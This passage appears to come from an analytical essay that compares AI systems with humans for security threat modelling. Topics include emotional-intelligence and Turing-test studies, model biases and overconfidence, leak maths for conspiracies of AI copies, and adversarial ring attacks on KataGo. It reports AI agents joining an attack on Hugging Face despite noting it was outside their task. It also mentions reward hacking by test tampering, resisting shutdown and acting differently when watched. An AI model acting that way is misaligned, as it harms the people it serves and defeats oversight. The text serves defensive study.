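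Learning from text avoids much of the difficulty Moravec described. Evolution took a very long time to produce human social skills, but people constantly write about what they feel and why, so a model can learn from that writing. People seldom write down how to grip a wet cup, which may be one reason robots are still clumsy.

The chips that run a language model do billions of exact calculations a second, but the model can't use them to work out a sum unless it has a calculator or can write and run a program. Otherwise it has to learn addition from examples. Text is full of sums like 2 + 2, but 48,317 + 26,955 may not appear anywhere, so the model needs a general method. It also writes the answer from left to right, while people who add on paper start from the right. The answer, 75,272, starts with 7 instead of 6 because of a carry from the next column. A model that answers immediately has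 to work out that carry before it writes the first digit.

A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with three more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on example conversations in which an assistant gives helpful answers. People or other models then compare replies, and more training makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters tend to like politeness and patience, so the assistant character usually has both. A developer who wanted a curt assistant could train one the same way.

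### Emotional intelligence tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five tests that psychologists had designed for people. One question asks whether an employee whose unpleasant supervisor leaves will most likely feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Others ask what someone should do about a crying colleague when a meeting starts in ten minutes. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The table compares the models' average with the average of the people researchers first tried each test on.

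| What the test measures | Models | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Managing emotions, in short scenes | 78% | 52% |
| Understanding emotions, in short scenes | 78% | 60% |
| Recognising mixed emotions | 85% | 67% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |

Overall, the models scored 81% and the people 56%. The people were mostly students, with some university staff and online workers, so they don't represent everyone. The correct answers came from experts or psychological theories, which may favour a system trained on a lot of psychology. Some of the questions are freely available online and could have been in the models' training data. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the models led by 30 points on the test about regulating one's own emotions, whose questions Schlegel and colleagues couldn't reprint for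 copyright reasons.

ChatGPT-4 could also write such tests. The researchers had it produce new versions of all five and gave the old and new versions to 467 people, who averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones. Some individual tests differed much more, with one new version much too easy (93%, against 69% for the original) and another much harder. Participants also found the new scenes slightly less varied.

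### Chatbots and physicians

Early evidence showed that chatbots could sound kind. In 2023 Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that physicians had already answered on a public forum. Health professionals rated 45% of the chatbot's replies as empathetic, compared with 5% of the physicians'. The model ChatGPT used then is now long out of date.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample and got the same result. It also found that the chatbot's replies contained more validation of the patient's feelings, more praise for seeking help and more encouragement to follow up, and that they seemed less hurried. A writer can put all of these features into a text without feeling anything. Participants also gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed a physician had written, whoever the real author was. The highest-rated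 replies were written by the chatbot but attributed to a physician.

Newer models don't all sound equally warm, so warmth doesn't simply increase with general ability. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors judged answers from physicians and language models to health questions from Reddit on ten qualities. In more than 90% of their ratings, they agreed that replies by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were empathetic. GPT-5 fell short of that level and did significantly worse than Gemini, but better than the physicians.

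A warm reply isn't necessarily good advice, either. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* found that physicians outperformed ChatGPT in answering real questions about drug treatment.

Schlegel and colleagues distinguish cognitive empathy, which is accurate reasoning about emotions, from affective empathy, which is feeling with someone. Their tests measure only the first, and the studies of patients' questions measure how well a reply expresses concern. It is unsafe to infer feeling from a language model's comforting words, because training rewards the words directly. People naturally make this inference because someone who comforts a friend usually understands the friend's emotions, shares them and expresses concern all at once. None of these experiments could show whether a model feels anything. Threat modelling seldom requires an answer to that question, because a system that can recognise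 fear and respond to it can exploit it whether or not the system feels fear itself.

### Passing for a person

The computer scientist Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if an interrogator couldn't reliably tell it from a person in a typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 284 students and paid online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Interrogators who were guessing would have picked the AI as the person half the time.

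GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 played under two sets of instructions. The short version told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The longer version added the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses some slang, rarely writes more than five words and doesn't know much about the world. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a rule-based program from 1966 that imitates a psychotherapist. The table covers 1,023 games.

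| AI system | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the person |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators picked it as the human much more often than they picked the real person. The persona was subdued and poorly informed, so in some ways it was closer to the robot of fiction than to a helpful assistant. Some interrogators even picked ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude and they expected an AI to be polite, the opposite of the stereotype in films.

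Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre or told their partner to ignore its previous instructions. People who used chatbots every day weren't reliably better at spotting one.

The persona may have worked through superficial tricks, such as leaving out full stops. Jones and Bergen reply that the model had to seem more human than a real person in every game it won, and that tricks alone couldn't achieve this. But the persona doubled the same model's success rate, so style clearly mattered a lot. The conversations were also short, and the interrogators had no stake in being right. A colleague who works with someone for months has many more chances to notice something wrong.

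Without such a disguise, the assistant character can be easy to recognise. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of expertise correctly identified ChatGPT's replies in 209 of 210 cases. Its median reply was 186 words long, compared with 77 for the physicians' replies. An attacker can remove clues like length with a paragraph of instructions.

### When the models learned to count

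For a few years, language models were the reverse of the fictional robot. In OpenAI's tests, its 2020 model GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time but got only about a tenth of its five-digit sums right. As late as 2024, popular chatbots often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Models process text as tokens, most of which are longer than a letter, so their input doesn't directly show how a word is spelled.

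Developers found several ways around these weaknesses. They can have a model write out its working, so that it can handle a sum one column at a time. They can also train it on huge numbers of problems whose answers a program can check, or let it use a calculator.

Language models have since improved at mathematics much harder than arithmetic. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The two sets aren't identical, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise. These problems have known answers, unlike the open conjectures on which Astra mostly failed in August.

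The idea that chatbots are charming but bad at arithmetic is also out of date. An analyst who relies on it might assume that an AI could write a convincing email to a bank but would get the accounts wrong. A current system may do both well, although it can still fail at a task that looks easier than either.

### Defences designed for the wrong machine

Someone who pictures AI as the cold, logical robot of fiction might expect to defeat it with a paradox. A language model given the sentence "this sentence is false" will probably explain the liar paradox.

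Expecting danger mainly from literal obedience is a more serious mistake. In Asimov's stories the robot misreads an order, so the remedy is to word the order better. A language model can usually work out what someone meant, but it may do something else anyway. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task, and then joined in. Tighter limits on their access might have helped prevent this, but clearer wording wouldn't have helped much.

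The old stories about robots that take orders literally are a better guide to how language models are trained than to how a finished model handles a conversation. If developers reward a model whenever its program passes a set of tests, they also reward it when it passes by tampering with the tests. The model may be able to explain that the developers wanted a working program, but its reward depends only on the test results.

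Staff who expect an AI to sound stiff will miss one that doesn't. Confirming any unusual request through a separate channel is safer than teaching staff to try the bizarre remarks that worked for Jones and Bergen's interrogators, because developers or attackers could train a model to handle those remarks. For example, an employee could use a number the company already has to call the colleague who supposedly sent the request. This check works however human the message sounds, and it also catches human impostors.

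If training makes every system sound warm, warmth is not evidence of good aims. Suppose that 1 in 100 systems has harmful aims, and that 95% of both harmful and harmless systems sound warm. Out of 10,000 systems, 95 harmful ones and 9,405 harmless ones will sound warm. The chance that a warm system is harmful is then 95 out of 9,500, or 1%, the same as for any system picked at random. Coldness would not be evidence of harmful aims either. These figures are invented, but the result holds whenever warmth is equally common among harmful and harmless systems.

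### A human surface or human motives

Some people think a chatbot's human manner covers an unfamiliar process. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's terms, a chatbot may be outwardly familiar and inwardly strange. For example, in 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had learned that explanation from human text, but had developed a different method through practice. If models explain their own motives in the same way, their explanations could sound sincere and still be wrong.

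Others, including Amodei, think human text shapes what a model does as well as how it talks. Novels, letters and court records describe what people do when someone threatens, flatters or betrays them, and a model that predicts such text has to learn how motives lead to actions. Training text also includes many stories about robots that turn on their makers, so a model might learn to act like HAL from *2001*. On this view, knowing how people behave helps to predict how an AI will behave, including when it behaves badly.

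Both views could be partly right. A model might calculate in a way no person does and still pursue something like revenge because revenge appears so often in its training text. It may also have picked up human errors of reasoning from the same text. But the two views lead to different expectations about tests. If the character is only a surface, an unusual situation may suddenly reveal behaviour that doesn't fit it. If the model also has human motives, it should behave much like a person with that character, even in situations its developers never trained it for. Testers can check by varying the model's instructions and circumstances, including whether it seems to be under observation, and recording what it does as well as what it says.

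## Human weaknesses that a machine may not share

In stories, the villain is often too vain to kill the hero without first explaining his plan, or an accomplice gets scared and goes to the police. Threat models also rely on human weaknesses, though less openly. An analyst who expects an intruder to tire, get careless or quarrel with accomplices will underestimate an AI that doesn't. However, a language model that learned human motives from its training text may have learned human weaknesses as well.

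Whether an AI shares a human weakness depends partly on what causes it in people. The cause may be the body, a social motive that evolved because people depend on one another, limited attention, or a learned habit. A language model can lack the cause and still behave as if it had the weakness, either because it imitates human text or because its training rewarded similar behavior.

### Body, social motives, attention and habit

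Fatigue comes from the body, and a language model has no muscles or need for sleep. When its context window fills up, a new instance with good notes can take over. A defender therefore gains little by trying to wear it down.

Fear also protects the body. Sotala attributes self-interest to evolution, since animals that look after themselves live long enough to breed. He thinks a copied mind might accept its own deletion if other copies survived. But he adds that almost any system with a goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't pursue the goal otherwise. An AI might therefore resist being switched off without the panic that can make a human fugitive give himself away.

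People get impatient partly because waiting is unpleasant and life is short. An instance of a model does nothing between messages, and a simple timer could restart it in six months. But training might still produce something like impatience, because a model rewarded for finishing within a limited number of steps may learn to rush. That might explain why one of the agents in the Hugging Face attack barely waited for objections to its risky plan.

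Boredom shifts a person's limited attention from a dull task to a more rewarding one, so a guard who has watched an empty corridor for five hours may miss an intruder. An AI agent can try its ten-thousandth password as carefully as its first. Models do overlook facts they have been given, but there is no obvious reason for this to happen more often when the work is dull.

Vanity and divided loyalty are social weaknesses, since people want to be admired and a conspirator may love someone on the other side. A language model has no career or family, so an investigator can't use either to tempt or threaten it. It may still respond to flattery, because people in its training text do and because raters tend to prefer agreeable replies. It can also have something like divided loyalties when its training, its operator's instructions and a user's request conflict. Such a conflict may be why one agent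 refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

Fictional villains explain their plans mainly because the audience needs to hear them, and real offenders sometimes boast because they want credit. A language model may have no such wish, but developers train it to explain its answers, and many models write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read what hundreds of agents had written about their aims, which no detective can do with a human gang. So an AI may reveal its plans more readily than a person would. But this habit is learned, and further training could weaken it or make the explanations misleading.

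These arguments are based on what causes the weaknesses, not on tests of models. Researchers have tested models more thoroughly for cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists first measured in people.

### Biases that models copy, lose or exaggerate

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people on moral dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the paper's four experiments. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans responded to the same 13 dilemmas, such as whether to expose wrongdoing at work, and the same 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group.

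People often judge a harm less severely if it results from doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung and colleagues found that language models showed this bias more strongly than people did when responding to moral dilemmas. Unlike the people, the models also tended to answer "no". A model might therefore advise an employee against reporting her boss if she asks "Should I report him?", but against staying silent if she asks "Should I keep quiet?" Both biases persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas and when they used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

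The last experiment compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the two biases. The version that had only learned to predict text showed neither bias, nor did one with further training on data from psychology experiments. The version trained as a chatbot showed both. At least in this model, the biases came from the training meant to make it a good assistant, not from imitating people.

A preference for inaction could keep an AI from taking a harmful step, but also from reporting one. The experiments tested advice, and an agent with tools may not act as it advises. The results may not carry over to other models either. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. *Robustness of large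 language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing the option labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that psychologists had used to reveal human biases about money and probability. In one pair of questions, people first imagine receiving $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a coin toss for another $1,000. Most take the $500. They then imagine receiving $2,000 and choose between a certain loss of $500 and a coin toss that could cost them $1,000. Most now gamble, although both questions offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

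On questions about preferences like these, larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. On questions about beliefs, such as how to judge a probability, larger and newer models were more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings made the models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improved their beliefs. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the latest ones may not combine humanlike preferences and rational beliefs in the same way.

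If a model copied the human response to losses, a defender about to cut off its access might provoke it into taking a bigger risk. But an attacker might reduce the bias by adding a sentence to the prompt. When Bini and colleagues told the models to think as rational investors, the models' answers became modestly more rational.

Removing a human bias doesn't guarantee good decisions, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports a study in which many biases in clinical recommendations were larger in models than in practising doctors.

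### Overconfidence

Sotala mentions the theory that people overestimate their chances of success because confidence helps them win allies. Language models didn't evolve to win allies, but they are overconfident in most tests anyway.

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave yes-or-no reasoning questions to five models and to people recruited online. The people got 66% right and thought they had got 70%. The models overestimated their accuracy by between 20 points (OpenAI's o1) and 60 points (GPT-3.5), and they overestimated it by more when they were less sure. A 10-point fall in confidence went with a fall in accuracy of about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1, but only about 5 points for people.

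The models' confidence also affected the people who consulted them. Participants who saw a model's answer became 5.6 to 7 points more accurate, but their overconfidence at least doubled. A human accomplice, or a guard who relies on an AI's advice, could therefore become overconfident too.

Models do better on other tests. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four chatbots on tasks that included predicting American football results and playing a drawing game. The chatbots' overall confidence matched their performance better than people's did in 13 of 24 comparisons, equally well in 4 and worse in 7. On 30 questions about a university whose data weren't online, people predicted 18 right answers and got 15.5. ChatGPT predicted 22.7 and got 16.3, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 predicted 18.9 and got 19.3.

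People usually judged themselves more accurately after finishing a task. The chatbots often didn't, and ChatGPT raised its estimate to 22.9 after answering the university questions. An intruder that can't tell how badly an attack is going may persist until someone notices. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that all the models they tested were overconfident, but some became less so and made much better decisions after they saw their own failures. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so better estimates might be enough to make such a model a more careful attacker.

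### How likely a conspiracy is to leak

Fear, vanity and divided loyalty all make it hard for a large group of people to keep a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how hard. He wanted to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings, which would have required the silence of up to 411,000 employees. For a conspiracy whose membership stays constant, his formula is

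L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

L is the chance that someone exposes the conspiracy within t years, N is the number of members, and p is each member's chance of leaking in a year, whether on purpose or by accident. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that nobody leaks in a given year.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency (NSA)'s PRISM surveillance programme, the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and counted entire workforces as knowing the secret, including all 30,000 NSA staff. This makes people look better at keeping secrets than they probably are. His three estimates ranged from 0.00000409 to 0.000245.

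Suppose 1,000 people keep a secret for ten years. With the lowest p, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 0.41%, so

L = 1 − e^(−10 × 0.0041) ≈ 4%

With the highest p, the yearly chance is about 21.7%, and L rises to about 89%. The conspiracy's estimated chance of failure therefore ranges from very low to very high, depending on the value of p.

Critics have attacked both the estimates and the mathematics. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that p rests on only three cases. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one reader calls the values completely unsupportable. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares Grimes to someone who judges all toupees by the bad ones he has noticed, since nobody can count the conspiracies that stayed secret. Grimes accepts that this might make his estimate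 of p too high, but thinks his generous membership counts more than make up for it.

The original paper's formula was also wrong for groups whose members die off. It made the chance that the secret had come out fall over time, although a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the risk year by year. The results for constant membership, including the example above, didn't change.

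Even the corrected formula works poorly for very large groups. It treats the yearly chance of a leak as a rate, which therefore can't exceed 1, so it never puts the chance of exposure in the first year above 63%. If a million people each had the lowest p, the chance that at least one would leak within a year would be about 98%.

### When the conspirators are copies

The formula also assumes that members leak independently, as *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* makes explicit in a later version of the model. The assumption is questionable even for people, since one whistleblower may encourage another. It is much less plausible for copies of one AI model, because whatever keeps one copy quiet will probably affect the others.

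In the extreme case, either every copy of the model reports a plot or none does. Suppose there is a 4% chance that training has produced a model that would report this plot within ten years. The table compares such copies with independent people who have the lowest value of p.

| Members | Chance of a leak among people | Chance of a leak among copies |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.04% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 4% |
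| 100,000 | 97% | 4% |

The 4% figure for copies is invented, but it doesn't change with the number of copies, so a defender who counts on larger conspiracies being easier to expose gets no help from the extra copies. But if the model does report conspiracies, the defender may receive a thousand reports at once.

Real copies fall between the two columns, because they have different instructions and information and their outputs are partly random. Shared training could explain why no agent in the records of the Hugging Face attack reported it, but so could shared circumstances. A yearly rate of leaks is also of little use for judging a plot that lasts five days.

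A developer can stage a plot and count how many copies of a model report it. Because the copies are similar, the result is better evidence about the other copies than one employee's honesty is about her colleagues', unless the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Auditors can also put the same question to many copies, since if one answers it honestly, most of the others may too.

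Using models from several developers should make their behaviour more independent, but perhaps not by much. According to *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), a model's estimate of how hard a question is predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic predicted whether agents would complete each of 100 programming tasks. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Both studies measured judgement, so they don't show whether different models would also keep the same secret.

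### Waiting for a slip, or assuming there will be none

A security team that detects a human intruder may decide to watch quietly until he gets careless or an accomplice comes forward. If the intruder is an AI, the team could wait for a mistake that never comes while the system keeps working without a break. Limits on access, short-lived passwords and independent checks of the logs don't depend on the intruder being tired, frightened or vain.

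Assuming that the AI is flawless is also a mistake, because defenders may then decide that simple measures are pointless. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, the agents completed between 22% and 35% of the tasks. Other instances of the same models then reviewed the work and predicted success rates between 61% and 77%. One reviewer was 85% confident in a one-line fix meant to make a program return an extra piece of information, but the fix failed. A second reviewer, told to look for faults, saw that another part of the program would leave the information out and gave the fix a 25% chance.

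The agents were also poor at judging work in progress. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell during 97% of its tasks, but it fell about as much on tasks the model completed as on those it failed. An intruder with this weakness might abandon a break-in that was about to succeed, or keep trying a method that had already set off an alarm. Developers have released stronger models since those tests in early 2026, so a defender should check which mistakes the latest models still make before relying on those mistakes.

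## Superhuman game players that make errors no human would make

Language models may have picked up human weaknesses from human text, but the strongest chess and Go programs learned mostly by playing against themselves, and they play far better than any person. Someone who pictures such a program as a stronger human champion will underestimate how unusual its good moves can be, and will trust it in positions where it falls into a trap that a beginner could avoid.

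### How self-play and tree search work

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it.

Modern Go programs combine a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program builds a tree of possible continuations by repeatedly following moves the network rates highly, adding a new position at the end of the line, and evaluating it with the network. Each pass is one visit, so the number of visits per move measures how much the program searches.

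During self-play, training adjusts the network so that its initial choice of move more closely matches the search's choice, and its estimate of winning more closely matches the game's result. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from. The original AlphaGo also learned from human games, but its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started with only the rules.

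### A move that looked like a mistake

Move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol shocked Go players so much that some thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made an error. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver says the move was a "shoulder hit", which Go players learn to play only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. The stone later became part of a pattern in the middle of the board that won the game.

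Marc Lanctot, another of AlphaGo's developers, watched from London with colleagues, one of whom was explaining the match to the rest. When the move appeared, that colleague paused in surprise, and the group spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan.

Someone monitoring an AI agent could face the same problem. An action that looks pointless may be a blunder or an important part of a plan, and the monitor can't tell which from its strangeness alone. A monitor who expects a clever system to act like a clever person may be too quick to dismiss the action as a blunder.

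### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can understand some of these unfamiliar ideas after seeing enough examples. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach AlphaZero's chess ideas to four leading grandmasters. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's network activity that were associated with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI system could learn the idea from examples. They then turned each idea into puzzles whose correct answer was the move AlphaZero chose.

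Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero's planned line moved a bishop to a square where a black pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The detour draws forward a pawn that protects Black's king, though it seems to waste a move. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Chess players learn to avoid such exchanges because the queen is worth more. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before studying it and two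 of four afterwards.

The results are encouraging but weak. All four grandmasters improved, together going from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, but the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions. One grandmaster also failed to learn an idea about valuing space on the board over extra pieces. He found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but considered and rejected its move in another puzzle afterwards.

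Schut and colleagues suspect that people overlook some moves because they rely on rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early. AlphaZero never learned those rules from a teacher, so it may be more flexible about when to follow them.

### Old knowledge rediscovered, and human play changed

People already knew much of what these programs learned. Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero, over 40 days of training, found the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years. It later dropped some of them for new ones, which professionals then studied and adopted. Schut and colleagues mention earlier research that found humanlike chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Some ideas work well under a game's rules whoever is playing, so a system that learns without human examples may still reach many human conclusions. Threat models can allow for a similar overlap in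 computer security, where a badly protected password is useful to any intruder.

There is good evidence that human players have learned from the programs. Lanctot cites a 2023 study that found people's play improved in the years after AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, examined professional games from 1980 to 2026 for what they call strategic tension, which is high when the fate of one part of the board depends heavily on what happens elsewhere. They measured it by adding stones at random to a position and recording which areas changed together in a program's forecast of who would control them.

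Tension was fairly steady until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. Professionals now play more like the programs. AlphaGo can't have started the rise, because it came years later, though earlier Go programs may have contributed.

High tension doesn't indicate skill either, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games, and random moves produce even more. Cerioli and colleagues therefore show a change in style, but rely on other research for the claim that players choose better moves. Some of that research also finds that players have converged on fewer patterns. People who learn from the same few programs may play more alike, and might then share the programs' mistakes.

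### Training a program to beat one opponent

An adversarial policy is a player trained to beat one particular opponent by provoking its errors, not by playing well in general. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such players against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

Wang and colleagues trained a new program, the attacker, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its losses. The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game to the full-strength KataGo. They therefore trained it first against early versions of KataGo, moved on to later ones as it improved, and then let KataGo search more and more before each move.

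In ordinary self-play, a program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The attacker used KataGo's network instead. It could query that network for KataGo's likely moves in any position, but had no access to its weights. Its search therefore favoured moves that would work against KataGo, even if they would fail against other opponents.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while stray enemy stones still stood in KataGo's territory. Two people would normally agree to remove such stones before counting the score, but the computer rules didn't allow for this, so KataGo lost. The attacker won 99.9% of games against a KataGo that used no search. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost every game.

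They repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a new attacker with a very different method.

### The ring attack, step by step

The new attacker, which Wang and colleagues call the cyclic adversary, wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones:

1. The attacker builds a small group that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
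3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late to save the ring, and the attacker captures it.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The attacker started the small group on move 20 and began to surround the ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with a simple move that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found.

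In games like this, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until close to the end. The estimate stays high while the opponent sets up the capture and often collapses just one move before it, so it can't serve as a warning.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to play much better than the best people. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, although with so few games the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Searching that much takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, or about six years on one graphics chip.

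More search helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing mistake against an earlier version of the attacker. With 500,000 search visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the attacker then learned to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from its later games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

### The weak player and the human copy

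The attacker itself is bad at Go. Wang and colleagues let the public play it online, where it was ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's rank, after more than 2,300 games. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat it. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. These results form a cycle, so a single scale of skill can't describe all three.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player who worked on the study, learned it from records of the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on a popular Go server. He still won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. In 2026, the top professional Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo two games to one, apparently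 without any such attack.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are also superhuman. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs. People have since used the ring attack by hand against several other programs.

### Why ordinary games didn't reveal the problem

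David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs have trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves. Wang and colleagues found support for this by changing a stone or two to break the loop. The change barely affected the actual state of the game but greatly altered KataGo's evaluation.

Rings are rare in normal play, so a program can have a superb record without handling them well. Suppose a dangerous ring appears in one ordinary game in 10,000 and the program always loses when it does. A test of 1,000 ordinary games would have about a 10% chance of including at least one. But an attacker who can produce a ring in every game would win nearly all of them.

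Self-play can keep the positions a program misjudges rare. Two copies of the program share the same misjudgement, so neither is likely to set a trap that exploits it, and the program gets little practice at escaping one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a similar problem when they all accepted the same mistaken idea about how the test would be scored.

### Three defences that failed

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to protect a Go program. They trained new attackers against each protected version, because a defence that stops only known attacks isn't much use against someone who can adapt.

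In December 2022, KataGo's developers had it practise against the ring attack by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which someone was carrying out the attack. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attacker. But after further training, the attacker could beat it again with slightly different rings. KataGo had learned to deal with particular examples without learning that rings in general can be in danger.

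Another attacker found a "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two of its stones. It then needs to capture one stone in return, but Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network is told which moves the rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits per move, although that version needed only 64 to play at a superhuman level. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched much more.

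Tseng and colleagues next trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until KataGo stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the stronger KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But the attacker from the ninth round and a newly trained one both beat it often, again with rings of stones.

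The attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. People see these as minor differences that make the trap no harder to escape, but what KataGo learned from one variation didn't carry over to the next. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them, which limited how many attacks it could train against.

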